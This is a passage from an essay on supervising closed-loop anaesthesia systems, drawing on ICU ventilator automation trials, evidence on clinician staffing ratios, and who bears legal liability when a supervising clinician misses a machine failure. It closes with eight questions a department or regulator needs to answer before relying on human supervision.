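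The American figures probably understate the danger of sharing one anaesthetist among several machines. Under the ASA's presence rule, each of those operating rooms should have had a nurse anaesthetist or trainee in it throughout, who could ventilate the patient when the anaesthesiologist was busy elsewhere. If a closed loop replaced that person, nobody could ventilate the patient until the anaesthesiologist returned.

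It's also doubtful that better machines would save many staff. *Larger anesthesia practitioner per operating room ratios are needed to prevent unnecessary non-operative time* (Dexter, Epstein and Titler, 2024) describes a suite of 24 rooms where each anaesthesiologist supervised trainees in two. Twelve anaesthesiologists should have been enough, but the suite needed at least 14 to cover every critical event on more than 90% of days. Inductions, breaks and assessments before surgery account for much of the demand for staff, and a system that runs the maintenance phase doesn't help with any of them. Dexter's group conclude that AI designed to make care during surgery safer has little or no potential to make operating rooms more productive.

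### What intensive care can show

Intensive care units already combine automation with shared supervision. Some ventilators adjust their own settings based on measurements such as the patient's breathing rate, exhaled carbon dioxide and blood oxygen. A nurse looks after one or two patients, and a doctor looks after many more.

Trials of these ventilators have had mixed results. François Lellouche and colleagues (2006) studied a system that gradually reduces the machine's support as the patient recovers. In 144 patients, it cut the median time on a ventilator from 12 days to 7.5. Louise Rose and colleagues (2008) found no such benefit from the same kind of system in an Australian unit with one nurse for each patient. The results may differ because the system helps most where staff are too busy to adjust the ventilator promptly.

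Newer systems control more of the settings. Jean-Michel Arnal and colleagues (2018) found that staff made about half as many manual changes with one of them. In the ACTiVE trial of more than 1,000 patients, the same technology did not significantly increase the number of days patients spent alive and off the ventilator.

These trials show that staff can run closed loops while looking after more than one patient, but not how well they catch failures, because the trials measured ventilation and recovery rather than supervision. Intensive care is also more forgiving than surgery in some ways, since no surgeon is operating and a nurse is usually within a few steps of the bed.

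A section of *Infection Prevention and Control Strategies According to the Type of Multidrug-Resistant Bacteria* reviews studies of how many patients an intensive care doctor can safely look after, and their results conflict. A French study found that patients were twice as likely to die during shifts in which each doctor had more than 14 patients as in those with fewer than eight. A British study also found a link between the number of patients per doctor and deaths, but a later one in Australia and New Zealand did not, and neither did a 2023 study of 29 American units. Many of these studies used average staffing, which can hide times when several patients got worse at once. They are a poor basis for choosing a safe number of patients per clinician in operating theatres.

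### Who answers for a missed failure

When a supervising clinician misses a machine's error, the law in many places makes the clinician the easiest person to blame. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, explain how this works in England and Wales. An injured patient can claim that the clinician was negligent, and the employer then normally pays. To sue the manufacturer under product liability law, the patient has to identify and prove a defect, which is slow and expensive. Software supplied without hardware doesn't seem to count as a product under the 1987 Act. A clinician who loses can seek a contribution from the software company, but the company may have excluded this in its contract. The European Union's new product liability rules do cover software sold from 9 December 2026.

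Having the employer pay doesn't fully protect the clinician, because the claim still depends on finding the clinician at fault. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out that a lawsuit can harm the clinician professionally and personally whoever pays, and that the developer has little incentive to fix a flaw for which someone else is liable.

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this arrangement a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even when they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447, after which public attention focused on the pilots, although the automation had also left them in a poor position to recover.

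Elish's argument only partly fits an anaesthetist, who decides whether to use automatic mode, can leave it at any time, and often has minutes to act. Lawton and colleagues describe a much worse situation for drivers in many Tesla collisions, where Autopilot switched off less than a second before impact. An anaesthetist who ignores a BIS alarm for ten minutes deserves much of the blame, but one who misses a silent leak for three minutes while treating a falling blood pressure may have done no worse than most colleagues would.

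Drills could help courts judge whether a clinician who missed a fault was negligent, which usually depends on what a reasonably competent clinician would have done. If half of a department's competent anaesthetists miss a certain fault in drills, it's hard to call the next one who misses it careless. It then makes more sense to ask why the hospital and the manufacturer relied on a safeguard that worked half the time. Some hospitals may avoid running drills because the results could raise that question, so there is a case for pooling results anonymously.

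The law might also affect how clinicians use the machine. HealthExec, summarising a JAMA analysis by Price and colleagues, reports that American doctors risk a lawsuit if they follow an AI system's advice to depart from standard care and the patient is harmed. Manual dosing is still standard care in most places, so an anaesthetist worried about being sued may switch to it sooner than the patient's condition warrants. The calculations above suggest that switching too early is a fairly minor mistake.

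### Questions to answer before relying on supervision

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that sets four conditions for real oversight. The clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess what it does, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. These conditions suit someone who reviews output, but a person supervising a closed loop could meet all four and still not notice a problem. A department or regulator therefore also needs to ask whether the supervisor would notice one.

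1. Which failures must the clinician catch, and how long do they have for each? "Monitor the system" is not an answer. "Notice a failed propofol line within 150 seconds" is.
2. What share do ordinary staff catch in time, in drills where they don't know what will go wrong? The answer should include the number of drills and cover nights as well as days.
3. Which of these failures could the machine detect by itself? If it could detect one and doesn't, the manufacturer should explain why a person has to.
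4. How would anyone find out about a failure that the clinician missed?
5. What happens to this patient when the clinician is busy with something else, including another patient? Someone should be able to name the person who will come and say how long they will take.
6. Can the clinician refuse or leave automatic mode without having to justify it to a manager, and do they do enough manual cases to dose safely afterwards?
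7. If the clinician misses a fault that most colleagues would also miss, who compensates the patient, and who has to fix the system?
8. What result would be bad enough to stop using automatic mode? A regulator might decide to tolerate no more than one uncaught failure in 10,000 cases. If the machine fails once in 2,000, clinicians then have to catch at least 80% of failures. A department that had caught 90 out of 100 in realistic drills could show that it met this standard, while one that had caught 18 out of 20 could not.
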